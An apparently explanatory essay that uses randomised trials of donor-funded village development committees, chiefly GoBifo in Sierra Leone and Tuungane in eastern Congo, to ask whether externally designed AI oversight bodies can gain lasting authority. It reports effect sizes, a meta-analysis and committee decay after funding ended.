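# Can externally designed oversight bodies for AI acquire durable authority quickly?

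## What would durable authority mean for an AI oversight body, and why look at village committees?

An AI oversight body is an organisation that reviews, tests or limits what others do with artificial intelligence. Three kinds matter here. An oversight board is a group of outsiders whom a company or government appoints to review its decisions about AI. A citizen panel brings together members of the public, often chosen by lot, to discuss a question about AI and recommend an answer. A safety institute is a technical organisation, usually inside a government, that tests AI models and studies their risks.

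A government or a company can announce an AI oversight body in a week and have it running within months. It is much harder to know whether an AI developer will still do what the body tells it to do in five years, and most AI bodies are too new to show this. Village committees funded by foreign aid have a longer record. Since the 1990s, donors have paid for new committees in tens of thousands of villages, under rules that outsiders wrote. Researchers have tested some of these programmes in randomised trials, and in Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo they went back years later to see what remained. No study connects these committees with AI bodies, so any lesson for AI oversight is an inference by analogy.

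### What counts as durable authority

An externally designed body gets its powers and rules from people who neither answer to it nor belong to the public it serves. A village committee whose membership rules come from a project office in the capital is a clear case. The sponsor is whoever creates and pays for the body, such as a donor, a government or a company. The overseen party is whoever the body exists to constrain, such as a village chief or an AI developer. An AI company that sets up a board to review its own conduct is both sponsor and overseen party, so its board is a borderline case of an externally designed body.

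An oversight body has durable authority if the party it oversees still acts on its decisions, against that party's own preference, after the sponsor's money or goodwill has gone. A developer that delays a model it already wanted to delay is not obeying the body, and a chief who follows a committee's rules while the next payment depends on doing so may be responding to the payment.

Bodies also differ in their legal footing, which may be a statute or treaty, or only an executive decision, a contract or a promise. Village committees tend to have little legal footing. *Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018), a review of seven aid programmes, places them generally below the lowest tier of the formal state.

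### How a village programme works

Community-driven development (CDD) is aid that gives a community a grant, a new committee to manage it, and outside staff who teach inclusive decision-making. After a war, the same model is called community-driven reconstruction. The World Bank had $42.6 billion in active CDD investments across 93 countries in 2022, according to *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023).

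The programme with the longest follow-up is GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), which the government of Sierra Leone ran with World Bank money after the civil war of 1991 to 2002. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) reports that each facilitator, a member of the project staff, looked after six villages, lived in one of them and spent about a day a week in each. Facilitation means these visits and the meetings and training in which staff teach a village the participation rules. Each GoBifo village received about six months of this contact, spread over three and a half years.

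The facilitator helped residents form a village development committee (VDC) to choose and run projects. The committee had to include women and young people, and in Sierra Leone "young people" includes adults up to 35. One of the three signatories to the community's bank account had to be a woman. Field staff recorded how many women and young people attended meetings and how many spoke.

The village then chose its projects and put them in a development plan. The plan went to the ward development committee, a local government body chaired by an elected councillor, and then to the district council for approval. The grant was $4,667 per village, or roughly $100 per household, and staff released each tranche only when the village could show that women and young people had taken part. (In most CDD programmes, Casey notes, the community also has to contribute about a tenth of the cost.) Villages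 spent the money on latrines, school repairs, community centres, seed, goats, and training in trades such as carpentry and soap-making. The project spent about as much on training, management and monitoring as it did on grants.

Finally, most of the staff left. The intensive phase ended in 2009. A lighter second phase began in 2010 and gave 60 of the 118 participating villages about $1,300 more each, and some project staff stayed on the government payroll until at least 2016. Casey and colleagues (2023) believe the villages received minimal support after 2012, though they lack reliable records of visits. For Sierra Leone, "after the funding" therefore means after most of the funding had ended.

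### Why anyone expected the committees to last

The designers of community-driven development (CDD) programs wanted them to do more than build facilities such as latrines. They expected that practice in running projects together would make later cooperation easier and change norms about who gets a say in decisions.

Casey and colleagues (2012) turn this into a cost model. In simplified form, the cost to a village of building something is

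cost = (price of materials × amount built) + cost of organising

Organising a project becomes easier as more residents take part and local institutions become more capable. Very poor villages can have many projects that would be worth more than they cost but that they cannot afford, so either cheaper materials or easier organising should lead to more building. A grant makes materials cheaper only while it lasts. A committee, a plan and a bank account make organising easier, and there is no obvious reason for that benefit to end when the staff leave. The World Bank's original proposal for GoBifo predicted that the new structures would become "the focal point for development interventions".

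The argument about norms depends on the quotas. A woman in a village where men have always done the talking faces social penalties for speaking up. If the rules require her to take part for three years, she may get better at it and face smaller penalties, and her neighbours may get used to hearing her. An AI counterpart would be a developer that has already hired the staff and written the procedures for handing models to outside testers, so the next handover takes little extra work.

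A rival prediction is that people follow the new procedures only as long as the money depends on them. Casey reports that this pattern has been called a "project bubble."

### Four tests of persistence

Four tests help to distinguish the ways an oversight body can fall short of durable authority: whether the body still exists, whether people still use it, whether the party it oversees still obeys it, and whether it has changed how people make decisions outside its remit.

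Existence is the easiest part of durable authority to check. The research teams in Sierra Leone recorded in 2009 and 2016 whether each village had a development committee. The equivalent check for AI is whether a safety institute still has staff and a budget after the government that founded it loses an election.

A committee can exist and never meet, so showing that people use it takes separate evidence. As GoBifo's main phase was ending, the researchers gave every village in the study, with or without GoBifo, six vouchers for a building-materials store. Each was worth about $17, but only if the village added about $33 of its own. It always made sense for a village to use all six, since it could resell the materials at a profit, but somebody had to call a meeting and collect the money. Every village got the same discount, so if GoBifo villages redeemed more vouchers, it would probably be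 because their new committees had made organising easier. A comparable test for AI would be whether a developer keeps sending its models to an institute for testing when nobody is pressing it to.

Obedience is the core of durable authority and the hardest part to observe. If a village committee votes for a latrine and the chief wants a meeting hall, the test is whether the village gets a latrine in a year when no donor is watching. The AI equivalent is a company holding back a model it wants to release because an oversight board told it to. The village evidence on obedience is indirect. GoBifo never aimed to sideline the chiefs, so they were an overseen party only in the loose sense that its rules gave other people a share in decisions that chiefs and elders had been used to dominating. Casey and colleagues (2012) also found that a traditional authority or elder chaired about half of the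 committees, and compliance proves very little when the overseen party runs the body.

The last test concerns decisions in which the body has no formal role. The researchers asked each village to choose between two presents worth about $40 each, a carton of batteries or many small bags of iodised salt, then stepped back from the meeting and took notes on who spoke. In two villages the chief decided in under a minute without consulting anyone. In another, an open discussion lasted nearly an hour and ended in a formal vote. If three years of inclusive project meetings had changed local habits, GoBifo villages should have made the choice more openly than other villages did. An AI example would be a ministry that once had to convene a citizen panel on facial recognition and later consults the public about AI in hospitals without being required to.

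### How to read the trials

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. By 2009 about 86% of GoBifo villages had a development committee, which looks like a triumph until one learns that 46% of the comparison villages had one too. Humanitarian groups had introduced them to many villages during the war, in the 1990s. The programme's own contribution was the difference, 40 percentage points. (By 2016 it had shrunk to 17.)

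That subtraction is only fair if the two groups were alike to begin with. If villages had volunteered, the well-organised ones would have come forward first, and their good organisation would have looked like an effect of the programme. So a computer randomly assigned 118 villages to receive GoBifo and 118 not to, in equal numbers within each ward. With 236 villages assigned at random, the two groups should start out much the same and go through the same elections, harvests and economic growth. Any later differences larger than chance would produce are then effects of the programme.

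Casey and colleagues (2012) measured 334 outcomes, so some would show a difference by chance. To avoid picking out the flattering ones, they agreed their hypotheses with the project staff in 2005, before the programme began, and filed a detailed analysis plan in 2009, before they looked at the results. They then showed that by selecting a handful of outcomes from their own data, they could make respectable-looking cases for two opposite and wrong conclusions: that GoBifo had strengthened village institutions, and that it had weakened them.

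The study sorts outcomes into two families. Hardware covers infrastructure, project set-up and economic activity, while software covers participation, trust and local institutions. The presence of a committee counts mainly as hardware, as part of project set-up, although the study also lists it among the software outcomes. A programme can therefore score well on hardware and pass the existence test without passing any of the other three tests.

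To compare effects on things as different as latrines and trust, researchers express each effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much villages normally differ from one another. Suppose that in villages without the programme, a typical meeting draws 50 adults, with a standard deviation of 20. If the programme raises attendance to 54, the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a village from the middle to ahead of about 58% of the others. An effect of 0.03 SD would add less than one person to the meeting. The researchers average many such figures into one index for each hypothesis.

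Each estimate also has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04 therefore suggests an effect between 0.12 and 0.28, which is clearly above zero. An estimate near zero rules out a large effect only if its standard error is small.

### What makes the village record useful

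AI oversight bodies are few, differ in almost every respect, and have no control group. If one collapses, it is hard to say whether the design, the sponsor or the politics was at fault. Village committees in community-driven development (CDD) programmes are numerous and follow a common template, with enough variation to learn from. Among the seven programmes that Casey reviews, Afghanistan's had villagers elect their councils by secret ballot, with equal numbers of men and women, while the first phase of the Congolese one offered only four days of technical training. Some trials deliberately varied a single feature. *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov) studied 500 Afghan villages and found that elected councils got food aid to needier people only where they had an explicit mandate to manage the distribution.

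Follow-ups are the rarest part of the evidence. Casey and colleagues (2023) returned to all 236 villages in Sierra Leone 11 years after the launch. In *Assessing the Longer Term Impact of Community-Driven Development Programs*, Mvukiyehe and van der Windt (2020) report on a Congolese programme that covered 1,250 villages from 2007 to 2012. The researchers went back in 2015.

Specialists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Samii (2023), in *Revisiting community-driven reconstruction in fragile states*, objects to the pessimism that the trials have encouraged, pointing to committees that endured where other governance institutions had collapsed and that took on services beyond their original infrastructure work. Overseeing an AI developer is very different from overseeing a village chief, and the objections to the comparison are serious. But the claim in both fields is that outsiders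 can write the rules for a new body, pay for its first few years and leave behind something that people still obey, and researchers have run controlled tests of that claim only in villages.

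## Did the village committees change local governance while the money flowed?

Five randomised trials, in Sierra Leone, eastern Congo, Liberia, Afghanistan and Sudan, measured the effects of community-driven development (CDD) as the main funding was ending or soon afterwards. The programmes mostly delivered what they paid for, and villages largely followed the participation rules when spending programme money. Researchers found little sign that villagers carried those rules into other decisions, with partial exceptions in Liberia and Afghanistan.

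### Sierra Leone

Casey and colleagues sorted GoBifo's possible effects into 12 hypotheses. Eleven were in the plan they filed in 2009. They added the one on project set-up while writing the article, using outcomes the plan had listed under other headings. The table gives the average effect for each hypothesis in standard deviations (SD).

| What GoBifo might improve | Type | Effect (SD) | Standard error |
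|---|---|---|---|
| Project set-up (committee, plan, bank account) | Hardware | 0.703 | 0.055 |
| Local public services | Hardware | 0.204 | 0.039 |
| Economic welfare | Hardware | 0.376 | 0.047 |
| Collective action | Software | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Inclusion of women, young people and the poor | Software | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Balance between chiefs and elected government | Software | 0.056 | 0.037 |
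| Trust | Software | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Community groups and networks | Software | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Information about local governance | Software | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Participation in local governance | Software | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Crime and conflict | Software | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Political and social attitudes | Software | 0.041 | 0.043 |

The hardware gains were large and visible. GoBifo raised the share of villages with a community bank account by 71 percentage points (from 8% without the programme), the share with a working latrine by 21 points (from 46%), and the share with a traditional midwife's post by 17 points (from 8%). GoBifo villages had 3.1 petty traders on average, compared with 2.4 in comparison villages, and 18% of their residents had recently attended trade training, compared with 6%. Little money seems to have gone missing. Villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments that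 the researchers checked with them.

GoBifo worsened one hardware outcome. About 29% of comparison villages had taken a funding proposal to a charity or donor, and GoBifo lowered this share by 15 percentage points. The World Bank had expected the new committees to become the focus for later development work. Instead, GoBifo's money may have replaced fundraising that villages would otherwise have done.

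The software effects average 0.028 SD, less than a tenth of the hardware average. Only the effect on participation in local governance looks different from zero, and the evidence for it is weak. If GoBifo had no effect on anything and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Considered alone, a result as strong as the one for participation would occur by chance 4.5% of the time. Adjusting for the other tests raises this to about 32%. The estimate also depends heavily on the existence of committees and village plans, which already count as hardware.

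One of the researchers' alternative analyses is more favourable to GoBifo. It includes only the hypotheses from 2005 and the outcomes that the team had measured before the programme began. The estimated effects are 0.134 SD (standard error 0.059) on collective action and 0.097 SD (0.043) on information. But this analysis uses 63 outcomes and leaves out the situations that the team set up to observe how villages behaved.

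Two of those situations were the building-materials vouchers and the choice between salt and batteries. Sixty-two of the 118 GoBifo villages redeemed vouchers, as did 64 of the 118 comparison villages, and both groups used about three of their six vouchers. On average, roughly 25 women attended each meeting about salt and batteries, and two spoke. GoBifo villages had 0.2 fewer women speakers, well within chance, and men were still twice as likely as women to speak. The nearest thing to a change was in voting. Ten percent of comparison villages put the choice to a vote, and the GoBifo figure was 7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 4.

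For the third test, the team gave each village a large plastic sheet and came back unannounced five months later. A village could share the sheet for drying grain, or an important resident could take it to patch a roof. Ninety per cent of comparison villages had used the sheet, and 86% of those had put it to a public purpose. In fewer than 3% of all villages, the sheet had gone on one person's roof. GoBifo made no detectable difference, but there was little abuse for it to reduce.

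GoBifo's quotas worked within the programme. Women were treasurers of 57% of the development committees in GoBifo villages, against 31% of the committees elsewhere. But the programme's effects tended not to extend beyond the programme itself. For example, GoBifo raised the share of villages with a communal farm by 23 percentage points, but there was no detectable rise in the number of people who worked on one.

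GoBifo's committees clearly existed. The voucher results suggest that villages did not use the committees to organise anything new, and the salt meetings suggest that decisions outside the committees' remit went on as before. None of the three situations directly tested whether villagers obeyed the committees.

### Eastern Congo

Tuungane ("let's join together" in Swahili) was a much larger programme that spent much less per person. Two aid organisations, the International Rescue Committee and CARE, ran it with British money in 1,250 villages from 2007. Staff explained to residents how elections work, and each village elected a committee of ten, usually five men and five women. An election counted only if at least 70% of adults voted. Electing local leaders was new to many people, since only 14% of chiefs in the study had come to office by election.

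The committee proposed how to spend $3,000, put the proposal to a yes-or-no vote, and reported its spending to about four public assemblies. Further payments depended on residents' approval. *Social and economic impacts of Tuungane* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2014) reports that about 0.7% of the population attended the committee training. The village grants came to roughly $1 per person per year, compared with about $4.50 in Sierra Leone.

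Public lotteries decided which clusters of villages took part. The researchers' main test was a second and separate gift of money. Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt (2017), in *Institutional Change by Imitation*, describe how it worked:

1. A research team called a village meeting and announced that the village would receive at least $900 for a project of its choice. The team asked the village to pick a project and name between two and eight people to manage the money, and gave no guidance on how to choose them.
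2. At a later private meeting, the team told those managers that the sum would actually be $1,000.
3. Aid workers who had not worked in the area before handed over the money.
4. Auditors came back to trace the spending, and interviewers asked ten households what they knew and what they had received.

The extra $100 showed whether leaders passed on information that only they had. The village had to spend the money within two months and could not make harmful purchases such as weapons, but it was otherwise free to do as it liked, including holding an election or letting the chief decide. If several rounds of elections and public accounts had formed habits, Tuungane villages should have handled the $1,000 differently from the others.

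| What the researchers measured | Villages without Tuungane | Effect of Tuungane | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $1,000 that auditors could not trace | 14.8% | −0.4 points | 2.1 |
| Residents who reported embezzlement | 12.9% | +0.6 points | 2.4 |
| Chief's advantage over an ordinary resident in getting the preferred project | 8.2 points | +1.3 points | 4.3 |
| Adults at the first meeting | 130 | −2 | 7.4 |
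| Share of spoken contributions made by men | 72.8% | +0.7 points | 1.4 |
| Residents who knew the true sum | 38.6% | +1.5 points | 3.2 |
| Residents willing to ask how the money was spent | 37.7% | +3.8 points | 3.3 |

The third row draws on private interviews held before the first meeting, in which interviewers asked the chief and five randomly chosen residents which project they wanted. The village's eventual project matched the chief's choice about eight percentage points more often than a resident's, and Tuungane did not narrow the gap.

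Villages elected 43% of the committees for the cash project, and the share was about the same with and without Tuungane. *Exporting Democratic Practices* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt, 2020) puts the number of villages in the cash test at 457 and again reports no evidence of an effect on capture or governance.

In 2014 Humphreys and colleagues reported two more hopeful results, but by 2017 they were more cautious about both. The first was that Tuungane villages put more women on the cash committees. Women made up 20% of the committees in Tuungane villages and 18% elsewhere, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers combined it with other measures of who sat on the committees. The second was that residents of Tuungane villages were more likely to complain when leaders had misused the money. The researchers had not registered this test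 in advance. It also compares only villages where something went wrong, and Tuungane may have affected which villages those were.

In about a quarter of the areas, chosen at random, the programme did not require committees to have equal numbers of men and women. Women still held about 30% of the seats there, well above their share of the cash committees. Humphreys and colleagues think Tuungane's general emphasis on including women explains at least part of that. If so, villages were choosing more women because they knew what the donor wanted. Requiring equal numbers raised the women's share further but did not improve attitudes towards women's roles.

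The people running Tuungane had expected more. Before the final data collection, the researchers surveyed 12 project staff and directors, and half thought it very likely that villages would manage projects more openly and fairly.

The trial has limits. The researchers wrote in 2017 that exposure lasted four years, and in 2020 that it lasted two. The 2014 report gives about four years for the whole programme and about two for its village phase. Humphreys, van der Windt and Sanchez de la Sierra note in *Local Accountability in Congo* that the results cover only the first phase, which accounted for about $3.7 million of the $18 million that went to projects. They consider this a bigger problem for the economic findings than for the social ones, because the first phase contained the main governance work.

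### Liberia, Afghanistan and Sudan

Casey summarises three more trials. The Liberian trial produced the most encouraging evidence on cooperation. The programme ran in 42 communities from 2006 to 2008, with 43 others for comparison. Afterwards, researchers invited 24 randomly chosen residents in each community to give money to a local project. The more they gave, the more the researchers added, up to a total of $420.

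Residents of programme communities gave 17 Liberian dollars (7.5%) more than the others. The standard error was 8, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 dollars. The researchers ran the game with mixed groups of men and women in some places and with women only in others, and the whole effect came from the mixed groups. They suggest that women already had their own associations and ways of organising, whereas a mixed group faced an unfamiliar situation in which the programme's methods were useful.

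That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one estimate only about two standard errors from zero. The Liberian programme did not measurably change reported trust or how often communities met. When Humphreys and colleagues compared the trials in 2017, they listed the Liberian effect as zero, although Humphreys had co-written the Liberian study.

Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme made the biggest break with local custom. It required half the members of the elected councils to be women, although purdah kept women out of public gatherings in much of the countryside. The programme gave villages an average of about $33,000, and the trial covered 500 villages between 2007 and 2011.

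Casey counts 82 outcomes concerning women. About 32% of them, or 26, moved in the right direction by at least a marginally significant amount. At the usual 10% threshold, chance alone would produce about four. So something did change, though the average effect was only about 0.03 SD. The more concrete gains included:

- girls attending school 0.28 more days a week;
- a rise of seven percentage points in prenatal care visits;
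- a rise of six points in the share of women who said they had voted in parliamentary elections.

Many of the other gains were in perceptions or in things close to the programme itself. For instance, more villages had a woman on a local council, but this follows almost automatically from a rule requiring it. Women did not feel better represented by these councils, and there was little evidence that more women worked or had more say at home. The food-aid experiment showed that the elected councils did not improve the customary institutions that continued alongside them. Survey answers on trust did not change either.

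The Sudanese programme aimed to repair social ties after war. Its trial was small, with 16 programme communities and eight comparison communities. Researchers had 24 residents in each community play games that involved giving to a needy family, trusting a neighbour with money and contributing to a common fund. The programme's combined effect on behaviour in the games was −0.12 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.08. Social networks were, if anything, smaller in the programme communities. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of one.

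### Combining the trials

Casey combined the four larger trials in a meta-analysis, a calculation that merges several studies into one estimate. Her method, inverse-precision weighting, gives more weight to the trials with the smallest standard errors:

pooled effect = sum of (effect ÷ standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ standard error²)

For public goods such as wells and latrines, Afghanistan's estimate has a standard error of 0.029, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.029², or about 1,189. Congo's standard error is 0.085, so its weight is about 138. The four weights add up to about 2,282. Multiplying each effect by its weight and adding the results gives about 274, which divided by 2,282 gives a pooled effect of 0.120. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √2,282, or 0.021.

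| Trial | Public goods: effect (standard error) | Share of weight | Economic welfare: effect (standard error) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.123 (0.029) | 52% | 0.015 (0.017) | 67% |
| Sierra Leone | 0.204 (0.039) | 29% | 0.376 (0.047) | 9% |
| Liberia | −0.027 (0.058) | 13% | 0.089 (0.032) | 19% |
| Congo | 0.013 (0.085) | 6% | −0.090 (0.060) | 5% |
| Pooled | 0.120 (0.021) | 100% | 0.055 (0.014) | 100% |

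A gain of 0.120 SD would put an average village ahead of about 55% of the others, and a gain of 0.055 SD would put it ahead of about 52%. Both gains are small, but so were the grants, which averaged around $5 per person per year.

The economic figure depends heavily on Sierra Leone. That trial has only 9% of the weight, but its large effect accounts for about 60% of the total. Without it, the pooled effect falls to 0.024 SD with a standard error of 0.015, which chance could explain. The formula also assumes that all four trials estimate one common effect, which is hard to believe when their results range from −0.090 to 0.376. Casey warns that the programmes and settings varied widely, and that new trials could shift the result. Her Congolese figures also come from a later survey than the cash test, after a second round of funding.

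No two trials measured the same thing about local institutions, so Casey compared the best observed behaviour from each instead of pooling the evidence. Sierra Leone, Congo and Sudan showed no effect, Afghanistan a mixed one and Liberia a positive one. She concludes that community-driven development delivers public goods and modest economic gains, but finds little evidence that it durably changes how communities make decisions.

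### Weak effects or weak measurement?

Good local governance is harder to measure than latrines. The trials might have found no change because their measures were poor, or because they had too few villages to detect a real one.

Casey answers the first worry by pointing to the variety of the measures. Researchers watched meetings, audited accounts, counted vouchers, ran games with real money, and surveyed households and leaders. She argues that any change in village institutions that escaped all of these probably did not matter much in practice. This is a strong reply unless the measures all share a flaw, and some evidence suggests they picked up real differences. In Sierra Leone, villages with more working public facilities in 2005 redeemed more vouchers four years later. The Congolese measures correctly showed that leaders were richer than other residents and that people complained more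 where money had gone missing.

The Congo team also tested whether villagers were saying what aid organisations wanted to hear. Interviewers told some respondents, chosen at random, that many NGOs favour elections for technical posts, and told others that many NGOs do not. The first group was 19 to 23 percentage points more likely to favour elections. This shows that people adjust their answers, which is a good reason to trust audits over surveys. But they did so about equally in villages with and without Tuungane, so this cannot explain why the two sets of villages looked alike. The team also looked for effects spilling over into neighbouring villages, which would have narrowed the gap between the two sets, and found none, though only 109 to 199 villages were suitable for that check.

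The studies in Sierra Leone and Congo differ in sample size. In Sierra Leone, GoBifo's average effect on local institutions ("software") probably lies between −0.012 and 0.068 SD. At the salt meetings, any increase in the number of women speaking was probably at most about one extra woman for every four or five villages. These results come close to proving that GoBifo's short-run effect on the measured outcomes was tiny.

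The Congolese results are less precise. Humphreys and colleagues argued in 2014 that low statistical power was not the problem, because the trial was large and many of the estimates were themselves small. That argument holds up well for the missing money. Roughly $150 of the $1,000 was untraceable, and Tuungane could have reduced that by about $45 at most. But for the combined measure of whether villages chose their committee and project by participatory methods, the estimate is 0.07 SD with a standard error of 0.093. The true effect could therefore be as high as 0.25 SD, which is larger than GoBifo's effect on public services. Humphreys and colleagues accept that the trial may have missed small positive effects.

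Some of the measures also left little room for improvement. In Sierra Leone, 98% of comparison villages held a meeting about the plastic sheet without any help from GoBifo, and in Congo many villages elected committees unprompted. Casey notes that between 85% and 95% of people in Sierra Leone, Congo and Afghanistan would already trust a neighbour with a financial transaction. But women's participation in public meetings had a great deal of room for improvement, and three and a half years of quotas in Sierra Leone made no detectable difference to it.

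The researchers may also have missed changes by interviewing the wrong people. In 2014 Humphreys and colleagues suggested that Tuungane might have mainly changed the leaders who attended its training, or that its lessons might apply only in structured settings such as another aid project. Interviews with randomly chosen residents would barely detect a change in fewer than 1% of the population. However, the programme was meant to spread new practices through the whole village, and the researchers and the International Rescue Committee based their 2007 hypotheses on this theory. If a few former committee members did become better at running aid projects, that is a benefit, but well short of what the designers intended.

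## What was left after the funding stopped?

Most of the buildings lasted, but the committees did less well. In Sierra Leone, GoBifo villages' lead over comparison villages in having committees more than halved in seven years. In eastern Congo, researchers could not detect any lead by 2015. Neither follow-up study found convincing evidence that power in the villages had shifted.

### Two return visits

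In 2016, 11 years after GoBifo's launch, Casey and colleagues sent survey teams back to all 236 villages. The teams inspected wells, latrines and markets, and they interviewed groups of local leaders. The budget did not cover household interviews, which had supplied about half of the 2009 measures of local institutions. The 2016 findings on trust and participation therefore rest mostly on what leaders said.

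The original lottery still makes the comparison fair, but the trial does not cleanly test what happens when a sponsor leaves, because the programme in effect faded out over a decade. GoBifo's second phase, which kept some staff on the payroll, cost nearly $3 million, more than the $2 million first phase, although the grants came to only about $78,000. The programme did not assign these grants by lottery, so comparing the 60 villages that received them with the other 58 would not show what the extra money did. If the remaining staff helped keep some committees going, fewer would have survived a sudden withdrawal.

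The Congolese follow-up has a similar problem. *Participatory Development in Fragile and Conflict-affected Contexts* (Laudati, Mvukiyehe and van der Windt, 2018) describes a 2015 survey that reached 734 of the 781 villages it aimed for in three provinces. Interviewers spoke to chiefs and to 3,402 residents, and inspected the nearest school and clinic. Unlike the earlier cash test, this survey came after Tuungane's larger projects. After the villages spent their $3,000 grants, members of neighbouring committees formed joint committees, each with $50,000 to $70,000 for one bigger project, usually a school or a clinic.

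Laudati and colleagues put the gap between the programme's end and the interviews at five years in their summary and about four years elsewhere. Four is the better figure, since they date Tuungane's first phase to 2007–2011. Mvukiyehe and van der Windt date the programme to 2007–2012, which would make the gap three years. In many villages it was even shorter. A second phase ran from 2011 to 2014 in about a third of the study's villages, including some from the original comparison group, and an extension was still running in some places when the interviewers arrived.

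### What was still standing

The table gives GoBifo's effects in both rounds, in SD.

| What GoBifo might improve | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 (standard error) | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All hardware** | 0.298 | 0.204 (0.040) | −0.094 (0.036) |
| Project set-up | 0.703 | 0.253 (0.067) | −0.450 (0.080) |
| Local public services | 0.204 | 0.228 (0.046) | +0.024 (0.041) |
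| Economic welfare | 0.376 | 0.240 (0.056) | −0.136 (0.062) |
| **All software** | 0.028 | 0.066 (0.025) | +0.038 (0.028) |
| Collective action | 0.012 | 0.098 (0.050) | +0.086 (0.061) |
| Inclusion | 0.002 | 0.036 (0.038) | +0.034 (0.045) |
| Balance between chiefs and elected government | 0.056 | −0.050 (0.056) | −0.106 (0.069) |
| Trust | 0.042 | 0.107 (0.057) | +0.064 (0.081) |
| Groups and networks | 0.028 | 0.149 (0.071) | +0.121 (0.074) |
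| Information | 0.038 | −0.036 (0.067) | −0.075 (0.072) |
| Participation in governance | 0.090 | 0.079 (0.060) | −0.011 (0.065) |
| Crime and conflict | 0.010 | −0.002 (0.063) | −0.012 (0.074) |
| Political and social attitudes | 0.041 | 0.154 (0.124) | +0.113 (0.126) |

About two-thirds of the hardware effect remained, and it lasted best for public facilities. Of 12 standard items, such as a well, a school or a grain store, GoBifo villages had 3.7 in working order in 2009 and 3.5 in 2016. Comparison villages had 2.7 and then 2.5. Casey and colleagues find this encouraging and cite a study of Kenyan wells from the 1980s, nearly half of which stopped working within a decade. They suggest that villages may look after what they have chosen for themselves. But the comparison villages maintained their smaller stock almost equally well, so there is no sign in these figures that the new committees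 made villages better at maintenance.

The GoBifo villages' economic lead shrank because the comparison villages gained more. On a count of five signs of economic activity, including petty traders and small shops, comparison villages rose from 2.3 to 3.0 and GoBifo villages from 2.8 to 3.3. Sierra Leone's economy grew by more than 5% a year over the period, and that growth reached villages with and without a project.

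Tuungane also left better buildings. School and clinic buildings in its areas both scored 0.16 SD higher than those elsewhere (standard errors 0.08 and 0.09). Clinics were better stocked with medicines and equipment, by 0.21 SD (standard error 0.10). The most visible gain was in school roofs. About 76% of schools in comparison areas had a good roof, and Tuungane raised the share by 12 percentage points, largely by replacing thatch with iron sheets. Parents no longer had to keep cutting thatch for repairs, and children could study when it rained.

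These effects are less certain than they look because Laudati and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make it easier for a gain to count as statistically significant. The gains were also limited to buildings. The survey found no improvement in the quality of teachers or nurses or in children's scores on a short exam, and household welfare was, if anything, slightly lower in Tuungane areas.

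A roof stays up whether or not anyone heeds the committee that chose it. Lasting infrastructure is therefore good news for aid, but weak evidence of the committee's authority.

### How quickly the committees disappeared

Project set-up had the largest fall in the table. Casey and colleagues describe the loss as roughly half, but a fall of 0.450 from 0.703 is 64%.

Between 2009 and 2016, the share of GoBifo villages with a committee fell from about 86% to about 60%, while the share elsewhere fell only from 46% to 43%. GoBifo's lead shrank from 40 percentage points to 17.

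Suppose that GoBifo's lead shrank by the same proportion every year. Then

lead after t years = 40 × (½)^(t ÷ h)

where h is the half-life, the time the lead takes to halve. Putting in a lead of 17 points after seven years gives

h = 7 × ln 2 ÷ ln(40 ÷ 17) ≈ 5.7 years

On that curve, the lead shrinks by about 11% a year and would be about 7 points in 2023 and 3 points in 2030.

Two observations cannot show that this is the right curve, because a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit them. A straight line that falls 3.3 points a year fits equally well, and on that line the lead would have disappeared by about 2021. So does a sudden drop to 17 points when the main grants ended, with no change afterwards, in which case the remaining committees might last for decades. The 2016 figure is also imprecise. With 118 villages in each group, a gap of 17 points has a standard error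 of about 6, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 30 points, which implies a half-life of between about 2 and 17 years. It would be a mistake to quote "about six years" as the life expectancy of an AI safety institute.

Casey and colleagues think the pattern fits the "project bubble" prediction, because villages seldom used the structures the project had created for anything else after it ended. Bank accounts and village plans faded much as the committees did. Visits from the ward development committee were somewhat more common in GoBifo villages in 2009, but that difference had gone by 2016. The officials seem to have come because the project's paperwork required their approval.

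In Congo, 39% of chiefs in comparison villages reported a village development committee in 2015. The figure for Tuungane villages was one point lower, with a standard error of 4, so any lead they still had was probably no more than about seven points. The comparison may understate that lead. Tuungane often joined several small settlements under one committee, and a chief might not have counted a committee shared with the neighbours. The second phase also set up committees in some of the original comparison villages, which would have narrowed the gap.

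Residents also remembered the building projects better than the elections. By 2015, 81% had heard of Tuungane, up from 65% in the first survey. When asked what it had been about, 64% of those who answered mentioned building projects. Only 9% mentioned elections, down from 25%, although the elections were the part the designers had hoped would spread.

### Did villages make decisions differently?

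In Sierra Leone, the overall effect on local institutions in 2016 was 0.066 standard deviations across 61 measures in the article's results table, but 0.059 across 63 measures in its introduction. Either way, the effect is statistically significant but small, equivalent to about one extra person at a village meeting of 50.

The estimated effect is 0.038 SD higher than in 2009, when it was 0.028 SD, but the rise has a standard error of 0.028 and could easily be chance. The mix of questions had also changed. On the questions that Casey and colleagues asked the same way both times, the effect fell slightly, from 0.086 SD in 2009 to 0.065 in 2016. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether the effect on institutions was growing or shrinking.

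Three of the nine software hypotheses improved notably: collective action, trust, and groups and networks. After adjustment for the number of tests, about one in ten results this strong would be a false positive. Much of the detail is also less impressive than these category names suggest. The largest gains in collective action were the presence of a committee and of a communal farm, which are close to hardware. The gains in trust included trust in aid organisations and in people from outside the village. Residents had met some helpful outsiders and remembered them well, but the programme did not set out to achieve this. The gain in groups was broader, with eight of nine kinds, from savings clubs to parent-teacher associations, changing in the right direction.

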